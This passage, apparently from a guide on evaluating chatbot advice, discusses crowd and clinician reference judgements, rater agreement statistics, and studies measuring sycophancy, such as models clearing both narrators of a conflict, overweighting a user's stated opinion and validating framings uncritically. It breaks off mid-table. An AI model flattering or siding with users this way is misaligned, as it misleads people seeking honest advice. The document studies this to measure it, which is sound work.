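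Nobody has yet turned this proposal into a standard test. Measures of distance apply directly to probabilities but not to free text. Khurana and colleagues surveyed 64 papers, and none examined how to convey disagreement to a user without spoiling the conversation. They want models to represent minority views, but acknowledge that a reply listing every perspective could overload the reader. A woman in distress may not want a breakdown of opinion, in which case the reply should probably avoid claims about "most people" rather than qualify them.

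### Verdicts from a forum

Polling 100 people about every story is expensive. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) instead uses existing verdicts from the Reddit forum AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Others reply with a short code meaning that the poster is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. The dataset contains 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 stories from November 2018 to April 2019.

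Lourie and colleagues keep the votes as counts, and the median story has eight votes. In one story, a man shuts the door on a salesman before he can speak, and a friend thinks this was rude. All seven voters blamed the salesman. This is weak evidence about the whole forum, because seven voters would all blame the salesman about 5% of the time even if only 65% of the forum did.

When votes are split, even a model that predicts the split exactly can't get a perfect score of zero. The main score in Scruples is cross-entropy, which averages $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gave to each vote. On a 60/40 question, a model that says 60/40 scores 0.67, which is the lowest possible average. A model that says 95/5 scores 1.23. An evaluator who expects a score of zero would therefore mistake the voters' disagreement for an error by the first model.

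Lourie and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable score as what an oracle would get if it knew the true shares for each story but not the individual votes. They can't determine these shares exactly from eight votes, so they first estimate how shares vary across all the stories, combine this with each story's votes, and average the oracle's score over the shares that remain plausible. In simulations with only three votes per story, the cross-entropy estimate was within about 1% of the true value.

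For Scruples, the best attainable cross-entropy was 0.742. The best model scored 1.030, and giving all five verdicts equal probability scores 1.609. On F1, which measures how well a single verdict is picked (higher is better), the estimated ceiling was 0.707, people reached 0.490, and the same model reached 0.302. Human performance is too low a target here because a person can give only one verdict and can't be expected to guess the most common one every time. The models date from around 2019, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the method of estimating a ceiling still applies.

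Scruples also distinguishes a confident prediction that half the voters will blame the poster from complete uncertainty about whether all or none of them will. A single figure of 50% could stand for either. Lourie and colleagues had some models output a distribution over the possible shares, much like the Beta distributions that describe how readers interpret a hedge. In advice, the same distinction separates "People really are divided about this" from "I can't tell what people would think".

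### Clinicians as the reference

Few evaluators would rely on Reddit votes to judge replies to someone with delusions or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies, some analysed or rated the model's replies, and some gave general guidance.

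Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies to serious mental-health situations as desirable or undesirable. They found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also used automated graders, and it estimated how many users are affected:

| Area | Drop in undesirable replies from GPT-4o, graded by clinicians | Compliance graded automatically, earlier GPT-5 → update | Estimated share of weekly users |
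|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (n = 677) | 27% → 92% | 0.07% with possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (n = 630) | 77% → 91% | 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% (n = 507) | 50% → 97% | 0.15% with possible signs of heightened attachment |

Clinicians and automated graders used different baselines, so their columns don't measure the same improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the two GPT-5 versions to 15 August and 3 October 2025, seven weeks apart. The references differ too. The automated graders check replies against OpenAI's own written guides to good and bad behaviour, which are also the basis for the headline claim that replies in actual use fell short 65–80% less often. Outside clinicians reviewed the policies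 behind these guides, but a reply that complies with a guide isn't necessarily one that a clinician has read and approved.

The clinicians' figures are more independent but incomplete. OpenAI gives no absolute rates for these ratings, so a 39% drop could mean a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. Even absolute rates would not show how often bad replies occur in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause them. It also doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

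The estimated shares of users are tiny, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users a week. If the October rates still held, 0.15% of 900 million would be about 1.35 million people, and 0.07% would be about 630,000. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These estimates also depend heavily on the detector. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds them all but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,700 people per million, well over twice the true number. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures substantially. The counts are based on signs in conversations, which can't establish a diagnosis or show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

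OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further work on risks that become clear only gradually. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The update also gave ChatGPT short notes about earlier conversations that had raised serious safety concerns. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create these notes and how long to use them. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The results come from internal tests of whether the model gave the "intended safe response", and OpenAI published no figure for how far clinicians agreed with that response.

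### Agreement beyond chance

In the 2025 report, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. Platformer, a technology newsletter, described the same result as disagreement in as many as 29% of cases. Neither figure shows how much agreement would have arisen by chance.

Suppose two clinicians grade 100 replies and agree on 74. If each calls 80 of the replies desirable, they would agree often even if they graded at random, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa removes this part. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

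$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each clinician had called only 50 replies desirable, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.48. The same 74% can therefore mean very little agreement beyond chance or a moderate amount. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't publish the shares needed to calculate kappa.

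In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used the same scoring guide to rate 360 replies written by language models on eight factors. Their intraclass correlations, which show how much of the variation in ratings comes from the replies rather than from the raters or chance, were between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed systematically because each applied a different but coherent clinical philosophy. Averaging such ratings may give a score that none of the three would defend.

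*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli et al., 2026) found much better agreement. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk. Each conversation had three raters, who did not know which chatbot they were reading. They rated it on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. All three gave the same rating in 75% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.77.

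Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Bentley and colleagues gave their raters a form with 30 specific items, including whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Two clinicians with different philosophies can agree on whether it did. The raters also trained together, got feedback during the study, and all worked for the same company, Spring Health. In practice rounds, they agreed less about chatbots with longer and more varied replies. The two studies also use different statistics, so 0.77 and 0.30 can't be compared directly. Even so, an evaluator who asks clinicians whether a reply to the debt question is good should expect less agreement than one who asks whether it mentions a crisis line.

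Bentley and colleagues also had a language model fill in the same form. Its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other. This doesn't make the model a better judge than a clinician, because a consensus of three people smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than any one person's ratings. The result suggests that an evaluator can use a model to apply the form to thousands of conversations without hiring clinicians for each, as long as the form has the right questions.

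### From "people say" to "is warranted"

A chatbot can match its reference perfectly and still give bad advice, because a whole crowd can be wrong. A crowd in 1950 would probably have told far more wives to stay with husbands who hit them than a crowd today would, and a chatbot calibrated to the 1950 crowd would have passed the evaluation. Lourie and colleagues present their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right, and they warn that one community's norms may not suit another.

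A chatbot's measured distance from the crowd therefore depends on who is in the crowd. Suppose the 100 people who split 60/40 come from two equal groups, one favouring leaving 90/10 and the other favouring staying 70/30. A chatbot that says 60/40 has a distance of zero from the combined crowd and 0.30 from each group. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that such groups may not be visible in one set of votes and that no population's judgements are universally correct. An entry in Scruples contains a story and its vote counts but not the voters' ages, countries or whether they had divorced, so nobody could identify such groups from it.

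The voters also hear only one side. In Scruples the poster tells the story, and 54% of the verdicts blame the other person while 30% blame the poster. Perhaps people mostly post when someone has treated them badly, or perhaps they leave out what would count against them. We can't tell which from the votes. A chatbot gets the same one-sided account, so matching the voters shows that it reacts to the story as they do. If the other person's version would have changed the voters' minds, a chatbot that matches them is wrong in the same direction.

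Forum votes may not be independent either. Lourie and colleagues count only comments that reply directly to the post, partly to make the verdicts more independent, but people can still read earlier comments before writing their own. Suppose half of the commenters judge for themselves and split 60/40, while the other half copy the leading verdict. The count will be 80/20. A chatbot that reports the independent 60/40 split would be 0.20 away from this reference, and a developer who trained it to close the gap would teach it to overstate how much people agree. An evaluator can avoid this by collecting judgements from people who can't see each other's answers. Any later study that uses this forum's verdicts as its reference, including one in *Science*, may have the same weakness.

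Researchers who use experts as the reference still have to choose whom to ask. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 people who worked as teachers, therapists, personal trainers or human resources staff, and called them experts while admitting that they "may not technically be". These raters compared replies to 50 posts about self-discipline, and preferred those of GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the comments that Reddit users had voted to the top. So a chatbot that imitated the top-voted comments would have moved closer to the crowd's preferences and further from those of the raters.

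The wording of the question also affected the rankings. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had 49 raters rank replies that a language model had revised. The raters ranked revised human comments first for overall quality, but revised GPT-4o replies first for long-term benefit. Nobody had followed the advice, so the long-term ranking is the raters' forecast.

Experts may also agree because they learned the same professional norms. Many therapists avoid telling clients whether to end a relationship, and a panel of them might mark down any reply that gives a verdict, whatever its merits. Their agreement would then show that the norm is widespread. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, the scoring guide treats encouraging professional care as best practice, and every rater worked for a company that provides mental-health care. Few people would object to encouraging someone who is suicidal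 to seek professional care. For the woman with the debt, a referral to a therapist could be good advice or a way of avoiding her question, and agreement among clinicians wouldn't show which it was.

Given these objections, a group's approval doesn't make a reply warranted, but it can still be worth measuring. Someone who builds a chatbot for a particular community may reasonably want it to predict what that community thinks, and a hospital may want replies that its own clinicians would accept. An evaluator can report such a result honestly by naming the group, the question, the number of raters and how far they agreed: "Over 200 stories, the chatbot's estimates were on average 0.12 from the private verdicts of 100 British adults per story." It also helps to use several groups, because if therapists, divorced people and a random sample of adults all reject a reply, one profession's norms or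 one forum's habits can't easily explain the rejection.

The crowd is the ground truth for factual claims about what people think or feel. If a chatbot tells the woman that "most people would feel betrayed", a good survey can show that claim to be false. But even if all 100 people surveyed said she should leave, that wouldn't establish that she should.

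## Testing a response for consistency and flattery

An evaluator can also look for faults without knowing the right answer, by comparing a chatbot's answers with each other. If the woman with the hidden debt and her partner each ask the same chatbot who was in the wrong, the two answers should be consistent.

### Telling the conflict from both sides

Suppose the woman describes what happened, and the chatbot gives a probability of 0.20 that she is mainly at fault. Her partner describes the same events in a separate conversation, and the chatbot gives a probability of 0.25 that he is mainly at fault. If exactly one of them is mainly at fault and both accounts contain the same facts, consistent probabilities would sum to 1, but these sum to 0.45.

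That puts a minimum on the error. Let $a$ and $b$ be the chatbot's two answers, and let $p$ be whatever probability the facts support for A being at fault, which makes B's probability $1-p$. Then

$$\max\big(\lvert a-p\rvert,\ \lvert b-(1-p)\rvert\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert 1-a-b\rvert$$

If the two answers are 0.20 and 0.25, at least one is off by 0.275 or more. If $p$ is 0.475, both are off by exactly 0.275. Any other value of $p$ makes one of the errors larger. The test doesn't show which answer is worse. The 0.20 may be exactly right, in which case the 0.25 should have been 0.80.

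A sum below 1 means the chatbot favours whoever is writing, and a sum above 1 means it is harder on the writer. Over many conflicts, the evaluator should average how far each sum is from 1, not the sums themselves, because one pair at 0.6 and another at 1.4 would average to 1 and wrongly suggest no bias.

Passing the test is weak evidence of good judgement. A chatbot would pass every time if it always blamed the woman in a couple, giving a 0.90 probability that she is at fault when she writes and a 0.10 probability that the man is at fault when he writes.

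The test fails when both people are at fault or neither is. If "at fault" no longer means "mainly at fault", the two probabilities should satisfy

$$P(A) + P(B) = 1 + P(\text{both}) - P(\text{neither})$$

A sum of 0.45 is then coherent if the chatbot assigns most of its probability to the couple having just been unlucky. To avoid this problem, the evaluator can ask for the probabilities of four options: only A, only B, both and neither. Suppose the answers, in that order, are 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% when A writes, and 45%, 10%, 25% and 20% when B writes. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is 0.35, so whatever single set of probabilities is correct, at least one of the two is 0.175 or more away from it.

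The test also fails when the two accounts contain different facts, and this is harder to fix. If the woman mentions that her name is on the loan and her partner leaves it out, a chatbot can correctly side with each of them. The evaluator therefore has to write both accounts from the same list of facts.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *ELEPHANT*, using verdicts instead of probabilities. They took 1,591 posts from the AmItheAsshole forum in which the forum had judged the writer not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the side of the person who had behaved badly. They then asked eleven models whether each narrator was in the wrong. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

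The lower rates are harder to interpret than the higher ones. A model that tossed a coin for every verdict would clear both narrators in 25% of pairs, more than GPT-5 did, and blame both in another 25%. The score counts only the pairs in which both narrators are cleared, so it can't by itself distinguish a bias towards the writer from randomness. An evaluator should publish how often the model clears both narrators and how often it blames both, and should ask for each verdict several times, since Cheng and colleagues collected only one reply per prompt.

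*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of siding with the user by 13 percentage points, although it remained substantial. So some of the apparent siding was probably a reasonable response to a story with missing facts.

Another result suggests that pleasing the user is only part of the explanation. As a possible remedy, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the narrator was no longer the user. The share of pairs in which the model cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. A one-sided account may persuade the model whoever presents it. The harm to someone asking about a partner could be the same either way, but training a model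 to flatter less might hardly change its verdicts.

Cheng and colleagues also used the two-sided design to test the manner of replies. The models validated both narrators' feelings in 60% of pairs and accepted both narrators' framing in 76%. Validating both narrators' feelings isn't contradictory, since a friend of the couple could tell her that the shock must have been awful and tell him that the shame must have been too. Sympathy for one side doesn't have to count against the other, as a verdict about fault does.

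### How far a user's opinion should count

Agreeing with a user isn't always flattery, because what the user thinks can be evidence. If the woman writes "I think he'll hide another debt", she has lived with him and the chatbot hasn't, so its estimate should probably rise. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

$$\frac{P(X\mid E)}{1-P(X\mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(X)}{1-P(X)}\times\frac{P(E\mid X)}{P(E\mid \neg X)}$$

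Here $X$ is the event that he hides another debt, and $E$ is the fact that she expects it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the share of people in her position who expect this when it is going to happen, divided by the share who expect it when it isn't. If those shares are 60% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5. A chatbot that started at a probability of 0.50 (odds of 1 to 1) should then move to 0.60 (odds of 1.5 to 1). If it moves to 0.85 (odds of about 5.7 to 1), it has treated her opinion as nearly four times as strong evidence as it is.

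Nobody has measured the 1.5. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a comparison. It tests models on three tasks: predicting how an unfinished conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether it is acceptable in a given country. The model first gives a probability after seeing some evidence but nobody's opinion. A second version of the prompt adds that a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and a third version changes this to "I believe". The opinion is the same in both, so *BASIL* counts the extra shift in the model's probability from the second version to the third as sycophancy.

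Shifts are measured in log odds, the logarithm of the odds in Bayes' rule. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.398 in total, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (taking natural logarithms). Of that, 0.323 appeared when a third person held the opinion, and only 0.075 came from the opinion being the user's. A test that only compared responses with and without the user's opinion would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy, although about four fifths of it was a response to anybody's opinion.

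All six models in the main results moved further for the user than for the third person. The extra shift was smallest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.069, and largest for Llama 3.2 1B, at 1.163. Starting from 50%, these shifts would lead to about 52% and 76%.

This comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the third person does. That is reasonable when both are reading about strangers, but the woman with the debt knows her partner, so a chatbot would be right to give her opinion more weight than a stranger's. A better comparison for her case would use someone equally well informed, such as a sister who lives with the couple.

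Atwell and colleagues also test whether a model's probabilities agree with each other. The model states how likely the outcome is before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were going to occur and if it weren't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to state after seeing the evidence. Suppose it answers 0.40, 0.60 and 0.30. The result is

$$\frac{0.60\times0.40}{0.60\times0.40+0.30\times0.60}\approx 0.57$$

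If the model gives 0.70 instead of 0.57, it has overreacted to the evidence, and a user's opinion that pushes it to 0.85 makes the error worse. If it gives 0.45, it has underreacted, and an opinion that pushes it to 0.55 reduces the error by accident.

In the experiments with GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion raised the typical error by 0.097 where the model had already reacted too strongly and lowered it by 0.104 where the model had reacted too weakly. The overall change was a negligible 0.012, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that the opinion did no damage.

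The models were far from consistent even before anyone gave an opinion. When they were asked directly for probabilities, their typical error against their own Bayesian answer ranged from 0.20 (GPT-4o-mini) to 0.45 (Mistral 7B). The formula for that answer also leaves out the user's opinion, in effect giving it no weight as evidence. A model that moved from 0.57 to 0.60 because the user had good reason for her view would therefore score slightly worse. The comparison with a third person suits the debt question better, as long as the evaluator chooses the right person.

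Models can also be trained for consistency, but one result shows the danger of measuring only part of it. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the answers that came closest to Bayes' rule. The model mostly stopped favouring the user, as the extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120. But a third person could now sway it much more easily. The shift for a third person's opinion rose from roughly zero to 0.657, and the total shift fell only from 1.161 to 0.776.

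The Bayesian test suits forecasts and factual claims best. Atwell and colleagues also apply it to moral judgements, describing it as a standard of coherence. But if the woman says "I think this was a betrayal", it is unclear what observable fact her opinion would be evidence of. She may be hinting at facts she has left out, and the chatbot could ask about them.

### Opposed and emotionally charged prompts

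AI companies use a looser version of the two-sided test for politics. In October 2025, OpenAI described testing ChatGPT on political questions worded in ways that range from neutral to emotionally charged. In November 2025, Anthropic described testing Claude on pairs of requests from opposing political sides. An evaluator might ask for one essay in favour of rent control and another against it, then compare how readily the model complied, how good the arguments were and how many caveats it added.

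A difference between two essays doesn't prove an error, because the evidence for the two positions may differ. Probabilities of 0.20 and 0.25 do prove an error when they should sum to 1. If a model added the same number of caveats to a claim that most economists accept and to one that most reject, it would look even-handed but be badly calibrated. Equal treatment is therefore a standard the evaluator chooses, and it suits questions of value better than questions of fact.

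The same approach works for the debt question. The evaluator writes a calm message and a furious one with identical facts, then compares the replies. More sympathy in the second reply would be natural. A higher estimate that her partner will do it again would be harder to defend, and a different answer about who owes the money would mean that at least one reply is wrong. In real conversations, anger can be evidence about the facts, since people may be angrier about a third betrayal than a first, so both messages need to state how many there were.

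### Measuring the manner of a reply

Some evaluators measure flattery from a single reply, without comparing it with a matching one. The best-known framework for this, ELEPHANT, uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants others to respect. In its first version, *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) defined social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that might impose on or correct them. They measured five behaviours in eight models. For four of the behaviours, they compared the models' replies with human replies to the same 3,027 requests for personal advice. For the fifth, moral endorsement, they used forum posts whose writers other users had blamed.

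| Behaviour | Example for the debt question | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | "Anyone would be shaken by this" | 76% | 22% |
| Moral endorsement | "You did nothing wrong" | 42% | The forum's verdict is the reference |
| Indirect language | "You might perhaps consider raising it with him" | 87% | 20% |
| Indirect action | Advice to breathe and reflect, with nothing about the loan | 53% | 17% |
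| Accepting the framing | Tips on leaving a manipulator, because she called him one | 90% | 60% |

The later version tested eleven models and found similar gaps. It dropped indirect action and replaced moral endorsement with the two-sided test. That was an improvement, because a model that disagrees with the forum may have different values, but a model that clears both sides of the same conflict, when the facts match, can't be applying a consistent view of who was at fault.

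The human rates show that chatbots write differently from people, but not that people get it right. A forum commenter who writes "End it" with no sympathy may be brisk only because a short reply is quick to write. Chatbots also tend to write long replies, and each behaviour is scored only as present or absent, so one kind clause in six paragraphs counts as much as a reply that only soothes. Cheng and colleagues say they don't treat the human answers as the truth, and they leave open how a chatbot should behave.

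The same replies can get very different scores depending on the baseline. Cheng and colleagues had no human replies to compare with for one dataset of 3,777 statements such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in the statement in 86% of cases. That is 36 points above a baseline of 50%, but 86 points above a baseline of 0%, which treats always challenging the assumption as the ideal.

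Results may also depend on whether the evaluator reaches the model through a programming interface (API) or a chat app. Developers can use an API to send prompts straight to the model, but most people use an app, where the company may have added its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two with an adapted version of ELEPHANT, using 1,000 posts for validation, indirectness and framing, and 1,000 matched pairs for the two-sided test. As its title indicates, sycophancy differs between them, so an evaluator who wants to describe what users receive should test the app.

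ELEPHANT's categories come from theory, and readers may not perceive flattery in the same categories. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, started from readers instead. In three samples with 877 people in total, each participant read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The list began with 30 statements and ended with eight, which fall into three groups:

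- Uncritical Agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, didn't disagree and didn't question assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

Rehani and colleagues tested the five-point scale on conversations with chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. In the second sample, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70. In the third, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92.

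The scale clearly detects instructed flattery. However, Rehani and colleagues treat the instructions as the ground truth, and a chatbot told to agree is correct to agree whenever the user is right. A chatbot told to challenge users will presumably also challenge those who have judged their situation well. So the result doesn't show that a high-scoring chatbot agreed more than it should have. Ordinary chatbots, which are given neither instruction, may also be much harder to tell apart.

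People who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24 in the two samples. Obsequiousness contributed almost nothing to this, as its correlations with empathy were 0.09 and −0.06. Excitement had the strongest correlation with empathy, at 0.45 in both samples, and Uncritical Agreement had a correlation of 0.34. Readers also trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. The link between empathy and sycophancy is therefore mostly a link between empathy and seeming interested or agreeable, and seeming interested may not be sycophantic at all.

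The total score is the average of the ratings on the eight statements, two of which concern excitement. If one chatbot gets the lowest rating on both of these and another gets the highest, their totals differ by a full point even when their other ratings are identical. That is about the same as the gap between the flattering and the challenging chatbots in the third sample (1.02 points). A chatbot could halve the gap by sounding bored, without giving better advice. Reporting the three groups separately avoids this problem.

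The participants were also bystanders. Rehani and colleagues point out that flattery may be harder to notice for the person receiving it, so the woman with the debt might give the reply she received a much lower score than a stranger would.

### Checking an automated grader

Human ratings are expensive, so most of these evaluations use a language model as the grader. Rehani and colleagues had three models apply their scale once to each of 838 conversations. All three separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 and 1.6 for the human raters.

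GPT-4 separated the chatbots more sharply than people did, but not necessarily more accurately. People saw only a small difference in Excitement, with averages of 3.93 and 3.51 in the second sample, while GPT-4's averages were 4.92 and 2.76. The human samples read only some of the 838 conversations, but that is unlikely to explain a gap five times as large. The model graders may have formed one overall impression of each chatbot and rated every statement to match. If so, they can identify a chatbot instructed to flatter, but their separate scores for agreement, flattery and excitement mean less than they appear to. Rehani and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish how stable the ratings are or how well the models agree with each other.

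Researchers can check a model grader by comparing its labels with people's labels for the same replies. For ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues had three annotators label 450 examples, 150 for each of three behaviours. GPT-4o matched the majority label at least 83% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was at least 0.65, so the agreement was well above chance. Using other models as graders gave similar scores.

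Even a good grader can distort a comparison between models and people. Suppose it is right 83% of the time, both when validation is present and when it is absent. If models actually validate 76% of the time and people 22%, the measured rates would be about 67% and 32%, and the gap would shrink from 54 points to 36. If the grader instead tended to mislabel chatbots' long, polite replies as validation, it would exaggerate the gap. An evaluator should therefore measure the grader's error rates separately for human and chatbot replies.

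Many graders also report how confident they are, and evaluators may want to keep only the high-confidence ratings. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) shows how to test whether this confidence matches the graders' accuracy. People first rate a sample of texts. The evaluator then chooses a tolerance, such as 10 points on a 100-point scale, and counts a model's rating as correct if it is within that distance of the human rating. The evaluator can use these results to calculate an ECE and a Brier score as usual.

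Suppose a grader scores 200 replies for flattery and gives each score a 90% chance of being within 10 points of the human rating. If only 110 of the scores are that close, its accuracy is 55% and its ECE is 0.35. Its Brier score is 0.37, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving a 50% chance.

Real graders did about as badly. Across 14 qualities of text, including politeness and formality, GPT-5-mini's rankings matched people's more closely than those of the other seven models, with an average correlation of 0.61, but its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.47. The lowest ECE was 0.18, for a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, when the researchers took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, but that model's correlation with the human ratings was only 0.43. So a grader may put replies in roughly the right order even when its confidence is a poor guide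 to which of its ratings are wrong.

Discarding the uncertain ratings can then make the results worse. In a case study, the three researchers used a model to rate how strongly sentences from the US central bank's meeting minutes favoured tighter monetary policy, and estimated how the ratings changed with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. When they kept only the model's ratings with more than 90% confidence, the slope fell to 0.026. An evaluator testing whether flattering replies make people less willing to apologise could underestimate the effect for the same reason.

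Standard corrections reduced the expected calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03 in many cases. But they often did this by giving nearly every rating the same confidence, which doesn't help an evaluator decide which replies a person should check.

Human raters should judge whether a reply contains flattery, not which reply they prefer. Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred replies in datasets of human preferences contained significantly more validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. A grader trained to predict preferences might therefore learn to reward the flattery it is meant to detect.

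### Deciding where support ends

Even a perfectly accurate grader would only count behaviours. If it finds validation in 76% of replies, someone still has to judge how many of those replies should have offered it. The common definitions of sycophancy don't specify what counts as excessive. Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as "excessive" protection of face, and Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define sycophancy as aligning with a user "excessively and/or uncritically".

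Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that evaluators must define this boundary before they try to detect replies that cross it, and that better detectors can't define it for them. They propose that a reply must meet three conditions to count as sycophantic. First, the user has given a cue, such as a belief, an assumption or a self-image. Second, the reply moves towards that cue. Third, the move damages what they call epistemic integrity, for example because the reply skips a needed correction, leaves a doubtful premise unexamined, overstates its certainty or omits a relevant alternative.

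Suppose the woman writes that her partner is a manipulator and that she is exhausted. The reply "That sounds exhausting" moves towards her cue but does no harm, so it is ordinary empathy. "Manipulators like him never change" meets all three conditions for sycophancy, because it accepts her description without question and adds a forecast nobody could justify. ELEPHANT might mark both replies as sycophantic, the first for validation and the second for accepting her framing.

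The third condition matters most, and to judge it, raters need some view of what a good reply would have contained. Two raters can disagree about whether "leave him" omitted a relevant alternative for the same reasons they disagree about whether the user should leave. Li and colleagues have tried their rule on only 48 items, and they describe the results as preliminary evidence that raters can apply it. The rule probably works best when a reply contains something raters can check, and less well for pure questions of value.

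An evaluator can narrow the disagreement by combining the rule with paired prompts. First, they list the points any acceptable reply to the debt question should make, such as that liability depends on the loan agreement and local law, and that the partner's motives are unknown. Then they send the message 100 times unchanged and 100 times with "I already know he did it to control me" added. If the point about his motives appears in 80 replies to the first version and 35 to the second, the added sentence prompted the change, and the 45-point drop measures both how far the replies shifted and how much worse they became. Her assertion might justify a little more suspicion of him, but she hasn't said how she knows, so the chatbot has no reason to stop mentioning that his motives are uncertain.

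## Measuring what people do after the conversation

An evaluator who finds that a chatbot flatters its users still doesn't know whether the flattery changes what they do. The woman with the hidden debt may read "you owe him nothing", feel better for an hour, and do what she would have done anyway. To find out, the evaluator has to pick something people do after the conversation and compare how often they do it after different replies.

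### Choosing the behaviour

The behaviour needs a description precise enough for two observers to agree on whether it happened. "She handles the situation better" is too vague, but "within two weeks she checks whose name is on the loan" is specific enough.

The evaluator also has to explain why more or less of the behaviour would be better. This is easy for checking the loan, because she needs to know about it whether she stays or leaves. Leaving him is a poor choice of measure, because a higher rate of leaving is good only if more of the women ought to leave, which nobody can verify. Following the chatbot's advice is also a poor choice, because the advice may be bad.

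Acts are better evidence than statements about acts, but studies often record something in between. An evaluator interested in apologies could record any of these:

| What the evaluator records | What it measures |
|---|---|
| She agrees that "I should apologise" | A belief about what she owes |
| She says she will apologise this week | An intention |
| She apologises in a letter that nobody will receive | An act that costs her nothing |
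| She sends the apology | An act with consequences |
| The other person confirms that she apologised | The same act, with a second witness |

People often don't do what they say they will. Levitt found that many participants who were certain they would make a change hadn't made it two months later. Researchers still use intentions because they are easier to measure. If 75% of one group and 50% of another intended to apologise, and 40% of those people followed through, 30% and 20% would actually apologise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, an evaluator would need about 55 people per group to compare intentions, but about 290 per group to compare actual apologies, and would have to contact everyone again later to count the apologies.

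The gap in intentions could also lead to no gap in behaviour. People who still want to apologise after a chatbot has told them they were right may be the most determined. If 60% of them went through with it, 30% of each group would apologise.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known experiments on this subject mostly record what people say. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first audited 11 models to see how often they affirm what a user has done or plans to do, then tested how such affirmation affects people.

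The audit measures the action endorsement rate, the share of replies that explicitly affirm the user's action out of all those that explicitly affirm it or explicitly don't affirm it.

| Prompts | Number | Average rate for models | Rate for people |
|---|---|---|---|
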